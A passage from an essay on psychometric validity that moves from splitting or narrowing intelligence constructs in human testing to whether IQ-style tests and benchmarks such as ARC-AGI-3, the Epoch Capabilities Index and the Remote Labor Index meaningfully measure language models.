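Serpico suggests that studying specific cognitive processes separately may be more productive than treating them as one thing. Scientists have often made progress this way, as when memory researchers separated implicit memory from the kind that recall tests detect. K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham similarly proposed dividing emotional intelligence into an ability, to be measured with problems that have right answers, and a personality trait, to be measured with self-reports.

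Separate test scores can be more informative than a single total. Brackett and Mayer (2003) gave people one ability test of emotional intelligence and two self-report questionnaires, and controlled for personality and verbal intelligence. The ability test predicted social deviance, one questionnaire predicted alcohol use, and people who scored higher on the other questionnaire did slightly worse academically. Combining the three scores into one total would have hidden these differences.

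The girl's psychologist could report 120 for words, 105 for patterns and 105 for digits, and leave out the total of 110. The school would then not have to accept anyone's view of how much each skill should count. But the separate scores are less reliable than the total because they come from shorter tests. If each part has a reliability of 0.75, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 21 points between two skills she is equally good at, so the 15-point gap between her word and pattern scores may be due to chance.

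It is also hard to know when to stop dividing intelligence into narrower abilities. J. P. Guilford proposed 120 in 1967 and later 150. Psychologists would have to compare 7,140 pairs to show that all 120 are distinct. Critics also doubted that anyone could measure such narrow abilities separately.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, show that reducing one of the two naming errors tends to increase the other. If psychologists give many related tests one label, they risk using the same name for different things. If they divide the tests between two labels, similar tests near the boundary end up with different names. To find a compromise, Wulff and Mata used a language model to compare the wording of personality questionnaires. The model predicted from wording alone how strongly the questionnaires correlate,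 and for questions not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the real values. They also proposed a scheme for personality measures with 75 percent fewer constructs.

Comparing wording could help psychologists find redundant questionnaires, but it is much less useful for intelligence tests, since a pattern puzzle has hardly any wording. Wulff and Mata also warn that similar descriptions can refer to different things, such as how stressed people feel and how much of the stress hormone cortisol they produce.

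Cronbach and Meehl also require new data from anyone who splits a construct after a failed prediction, for example by distinguishing types of anxiety. Otherwise, a psychologist could explain away any failed prediction about intelligence by claiming that there are two kinds and that the test doesn't measure the kind the prediction was about.

### Keep the score and drop the claim

A more cautious psychologist could keep using the girl's score to predict her marks but stop saying it measures intelligence. Anastasi took this position, at least in places, in 1950, when she wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". Charles Spiker and Boyd McCandless also wanted to replace validation with a record of what each test predicts.

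This lets people check everything the psychologist claims. If the score is only an index, as it is in a formative model, nobody needs to ask what underlying trait produces it. The school could test whether children with higher scores cope better in the harder class and ignore the dispute over g.

Cronbach and Meehl objected that test users often have to make predictions about situations nobody has studied. A counselor, for example, may have to advise a student about an unusual career for which there are no correlations to look up. Without some idea of what the test measures, the counselor has no reason to expect the score to be relevant.

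Spiker and McCandless suggested that if a new test predicts scores on an established one, psychologists could apply to it the evidence already collected for the established test. Thurstone had warned against this step with the Army Alpha, and it is risky even when the tests are very similar. If they correlate at 0.95 and the established test correlates with marks at 0.60, the new test's correlation with marks could still be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.82.

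An index can also predict well because it captures familiar characteristics, which its users would want to know. Earlier research had found that mixed measures of emotional intelligence predict job performance even after controlling for cognitive ability and the main personality traits. *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* found that seven familiar characteristics, including conscientiousness, general mental ability and people's ratings of their own performance, together accounted for about 62 percent of the variance in scores on these measures. The measures no longer predicted job performance once all seven were controlled for.

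An employer who wants only a prediction might keep the questionnaire anyway. But if it works partly because people rate their own performance, it could fail when applicants have a reason to boast. An employer who knows only that it has worked in the past would have no reason to expect this. Using the questionnaire without a claim about what it measures is therefore safest when new applicants closely resemble the earlier group and have the same reasons to answer honestly.

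Dropping the word "intelligence" would also help. If the psychologist thinks of 110 only as a predictor of school marks but calls it an intelligence score, the girl's parents will think it measures more than that.

### Build a theory for one purpose

Anna Alexandrova, whose criticism of well-being questionnaires appeared earlier, argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) that researchers need theories of well-being, but that these can cover particular kinds of people in particular circumstances rather than everybody. With Ramesh Raghavan, she proposed one for children. Roughly, a child is doing well if she is both developing the abilities she will need later and engaging with the world as a child should, for instance with curiosity and a sense of security. This theory would not suit a dying man, but it gives people who work with children something definite to look for.

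A school could do the same with intelligence. It might decide that what matters for the harder class is how quickly a child learns unfamiliar mathematics from a teacher. The girl's forty questions don't test this directly. It might be better to teach her a new topic over three lessons and measure how much she can do after each, which psychologists call dynamic testing. The school would then know why it was asking its questions, though dynamic testing takes much more of the tester's time than an ordinary test, and the results may depend on how well the tester teaches.

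Binet's original task was almost as modest, but his successors used the scale for much more, and the theory did not keep up.

This approach has support in educational research, where psychologists have many overlapping constructs for how students control their own learning. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* argues that studies rarely settle which construct is best, because each usually has some evidence in its favor. One alternative it proposes is to organize research around problems instead of theories. Researchers could then ask, for example, what helps students finish their homework, and use whichever construct helps answer that.

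Defining intelligence by purpose makes results harder to combine. If a school takes intelligence to be learning from a teacher, and an army takes it to be solving problems without one, their scores can't show whether pupils are more intelligent than recruits. If both call what they measure "intelligence", they will also commit the jingle fallacy. Someone also has to choose the purpose, since a school that wants to know who will need extra help may need a different test from one that wants to know who will win prizes.

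However, a narrow theory can become broader if people test it outside the setting where it first worked, as seismologists did with Richter's scale. Once the school knew which children learned mathematics quickly from a teacher, it could check whether the same children also learned history quickly, or learned mathematics quickly from a book.

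## Do tests of intelligence work on machines?

Researchers have given language models IQ tests, college entrance exams and personality questionnaires. Giving a machine a test designed for people is a much larger step than using the test to measure a different skill in people. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's results on the SAT and other exams next to the distribution of human scores. Readers could easily conclude that a model that beats most applicants on the SAT also thinks better than they do.

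### The same score from a child and a model

Suppose a language model takes the girl's forty-question test and also gets 31 right. Psychologists can make some predictions from her score because they have studied many children who took such tests and know roughly what tends to go with a score like hers. They would have to find out separately what goes with the same score in a language model.

One difference is that the model may have seen the answers. The text that developers train it on, much of it from the internet, can include test questions with their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorized the answers to 30 percent of a test and can work out half of the remaining questions, its score will be:

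0.30 + (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.65

A model that can solve 50 percent of a certain kind of question might score 65 percent on a test because it has memorized some of the answers, and a tester who didn't know this would overestimate its ability. Testers can check for memorization by changing details that shouldn't matter. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted models' scores. Something besides arithmetic ability was affecting the results, though not necessarily memorization.

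A model may also have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. A person who knows enough law to pass the bar exam rarely invents court cases. GPT-4 passed the exam, but language models do invent cases. A judge in Wyoming punished three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite the Wyoming case as a warning against giving human tests to machines. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They argue that reading a model's test score as a measurement of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being tested. Psychologists fit a test to the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Before using it to compare those adults with language models,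 researchers would have to check for measurement invariance, as they do when comparing generations.

Personality questionnaires show how little a human-looking score can mean. People's average scores for the main personality traits are near the middle of a 1-to-5 scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. Psychologists reverse the scoring of some questions, so answering 4 to "I talk a lot" earns four points for extraversion, while answering 4 to "I rarely talk" earns two. If half the questions are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything will average 3 and look like an ordinary person. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do repeat one answer this way.

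In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also looked at correlations. They asked four older models 13 questions about Amazon's product recommendations and found that the answers generally met the usual criteria for validity. But each model could see its earlier answers when it chose the next one, so it may simply have stayed consistent with them. Consistent answers don't establish that a test is valid, since Maul's respondents also answered consistently about gavagai, a made-up word.

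### Starting from human abilities

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for machines, and new constructs where the human ones don't fit. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes starting from the theory of human abilities and revising it as evidence comes in.

Freiesleben uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, in which reasoning is one of several broad abilities. A researcher would write separate tests for the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or drawing a conclusion from premises. She would check each test, combine the results into a reasoning score, and then see whether this score relates to working memory and other abilities as the theory predicts. This method comes from Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben prefers it to Borsboom's causal account because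 it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute that causes its scores.

The best argument for starting with a theory of human intelligence is that tests based on it can check what people expect of a model. Most people who hear that a model reasons well will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. Sühr and colleagues partly agree, writing that a claim to measure "machine intelligence" must make sense in terms of what psychologists have established about people.

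Some studies suggest that models do very well on reasoning tests and badly on working memory tests, although people's scores on the two are closely related. Either the tests are poor or the theory based on people does not hold for models. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the tests first, since designers of AI tests are only starting to adopt psychologists' standards. This is sensible, but if models can reason without much working memory, researchers who keep repairing their tests until the two scores correlate will be building the human pattern into their results.

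Researchers who test AI models have some advantages over psychologists who test people. They can give one model thousands of tasks without tiring it. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can train every model on the same practice material before a test.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a language model benchmark at a leading conference.

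| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Questions reused from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Questions from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined the concept they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept has several rival definitions or no clear one. Only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Nearly half of the benchmarks gave no evidence for their validity. These figures are approximate because two people reviewing the same article agreed only moderately well.

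The 84 percent that used no statistical test may have reported differences that were due to chance. If two equally good models each answer a separate random sample of 200 questions and get about 70 percent right, chance will typically separate their scores by 4 or 5 points. A 4-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

Reused questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high score doesn't show that a model can work with large numbers, which are difficult for language models. The mix of questions affects the score too. MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam-style questions, has 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd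 to say that a model became more generally intelligent because its developers gave it extra training in law.

A flawed benchmark can still support a modest claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is reasonable evidence that the system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The difference can have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the signs that a model poses a systemic risk.

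### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, began by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a machine's high score on a test may reflect its programmers' intelligence rather than its own. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. Programmers can look at such puzzles, work out a method and write it into the program. Like Gignac and Szodorai, and unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet therefore needed tasks that were new to whoever took the test.

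Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests that it says measure general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples of how one pattern turns into another and has to work out the rule. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24 percent on the second test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on it in November 2026.

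*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third test in March. It consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The scoring squares this ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. All the leading models scored below 1 percent at first, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

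People solved 100 percent of the games, but this doesn't mean that each person solved all of them. The Decoder pointed out that the human and machine figures are on different scales.

Chollet said at the time that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model, which was connected to the games by different software in each case. It scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it carried forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 percent in a setup that also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of the levels.

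The second setup seems closer to how people play, since a person can usually remember what she was thinking two moves ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the first. OpenAI had already disputed the settings for an earlier model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

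By November the test could hardly separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. (The list gives GPT-6 nearly 100 percent, so it evidently uses the more favorable setup.)

Companies and testers have drawn different conclusions from these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the world's most intelligent and cites the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals that many human tasks lack.

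ARC Prize's interpretation is the better one, but the low scores in March deserved just as much caution. Its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI systems, which makes machines look worse than they would on a random sample of tasks. When a model later masters these tasks, it has closed one gap that the designers found, and there may be others. Still, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most of the successful players needed, which is the kind of ability Chollet set out to measure.

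### Ten abilities in equal shares

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a definition, but a very different one. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

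| Ability, each out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

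GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with those two results would probably have a brain injury. The separate scores are useful because the total of 57 percent doesn't show this gap.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the scores can let great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would get zero, because each scored zero on at least one ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent.

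Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that AGI requires 100 percent, so no system without long-term memory would qualify. This defends their definition, but scores below 100 still depend on how the abilities are weighted. If storing memories counted double, GPT-5 would get 57 points out of 110, or about 52 percent. The theory they borrowed does not determine which weighting is right for a machine.

"A Definition of AGI" specifies kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace questions that models may have memorized. But two testers who choose different questions may give the same model different scores. OpenAI has also released several newer models since the paper scored GPT-5.

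### One scale for many benchmarks

Other researchers start with the scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI publishes. It assumes that:

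score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. This is Rasch's equation with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through a third model that was tested on some benchmarks from each set.

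According to Epoch AI, the index combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026. Its scale is defined by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In its November 11, 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, but predictions based on it did fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in similar data and named it "Claudiness". Models high in Claudiness, often Anthropic's Claude models, are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

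The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues admit that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, their method would give it roughly double the weight, even though the questions were the same. Any score that combines several abilities has this problem when there is no agreed list of which abilities to include.

### General ability or model size?

Researchers often support a new benchmark by showing that its scores correlate with those of older ones. Sühr and colleagues object that all these benchmarks might instead reflect how much computing power went into training each model.

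Kearns examined a version of this problem in a master's thesis posted online in February 2026. Language models differ enormously in size (how many adjustable numbers they contain), and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose translation and arithmetic each correlate at 0.80 with size and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate with each other at 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80), and a factor analysis of many such skills would show a strong general factor. But among models of the same size, translation and arithmetic would not correlate at all. A psychologist who tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together would have a similar problem, which is one reason to compare the girl only with other twelve-year-olds.

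Kearns analyzed a large public collection of AI models' scores on difficult language tasks. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a stand-in for the AI models' size. Kearns instead proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size helps to predict several capabilities, and those capabilities, with some measurement error, predict its scores. Ordinary factor models leave out size, while the "scaling laws" that computer scientists use to predict performance from size leave out measurement error. The structured capabilities model removed the dominant factor and fitted the scores better than the factor models, even after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted results better than the method based on scaling laws on tasks it had not been fitted to.

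This doesn't prove that models lack general ability, because larger models might perform better by having more of it. But a factor that mostly tracks size does little to explain why one model outperforms another of the same size. Such collections may also provide less evidence than they seem to. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of a few originals, so their results aren't fully independent.

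Training with more computing power probably does not explain all of the rise in Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, since their results ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

### Are the points equal?

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and calls the scale linear. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Under the index's formula, if 10 points raise a model's expected score on some benchmark from 50 to 73 percent, another 10 points will raise it to 88 percent. Each step multiplies the ratio of success to failure by about 2.7.

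However, the equal steps come from assuming this particular curve, as Terman and Merrill's came from assuming a bell curve. As with IQ, someone could stretch the upper end of the scale without changing the ranking, and a curve changed to match would fit the scores equally well.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure for other models is 6 points a year. The claim that progress has more than doubled in speed assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

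Another measure of progress, the time horizon, is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so going from one-hour to two-hour tasks was worth about as many points as going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks, although the second step adds 16 times as many hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) likens the time horizon to the Lexile program for reading, since both tie an abstract ability to something outside the test. Epoch AI gave up that link in its index to include many more benchmarks.

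The ranking of models on a test is often more reliable than the differences between their scores. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues warn that this holds only for models trained on the same data, so it offers little support for comparing machines with people.

### Counting finished projects

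The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's, which requires no concept of intelligence. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

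| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | 41.3% |

ARC-AGI-3 ranks these two models in the opposite order from the other tests, but both score so close to the maximum that the difference means little. Epoch's index ranks them in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, but nobody could have guessed from a 5-point lead that one model would complete about twice as many projects as the other. Two models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but with more, researchers could use completed projects as a criterion for judging the other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation.

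A percentage of projects is also easier to interpret than a point on an index. If the projects are the same, going from 2.5 to 41.3 percent means completing more than 16 times as many of them to a professional standard. The 41.3 percent figure applies to all freelance work only if the projects are a fair sample of that work. People judge the results, and they may disagree about whether a design or a video is good enough.

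Training for a test made up of freelance projects is less of a problem than training for an intelligence test. If a company trains its model on thousands of other freelance projects and the model then does better on the test, it has probably become more useful to clients. The gain would be misleading if the training had included the test projects, or had only taught the model what the judges like.

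The Remote Labor Index has the same weakness as Anastasi's proposal to claim nothing beyond the criterion. A client with an unusual project cannot infer from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent whether the model can complete it, though she could have the model try.
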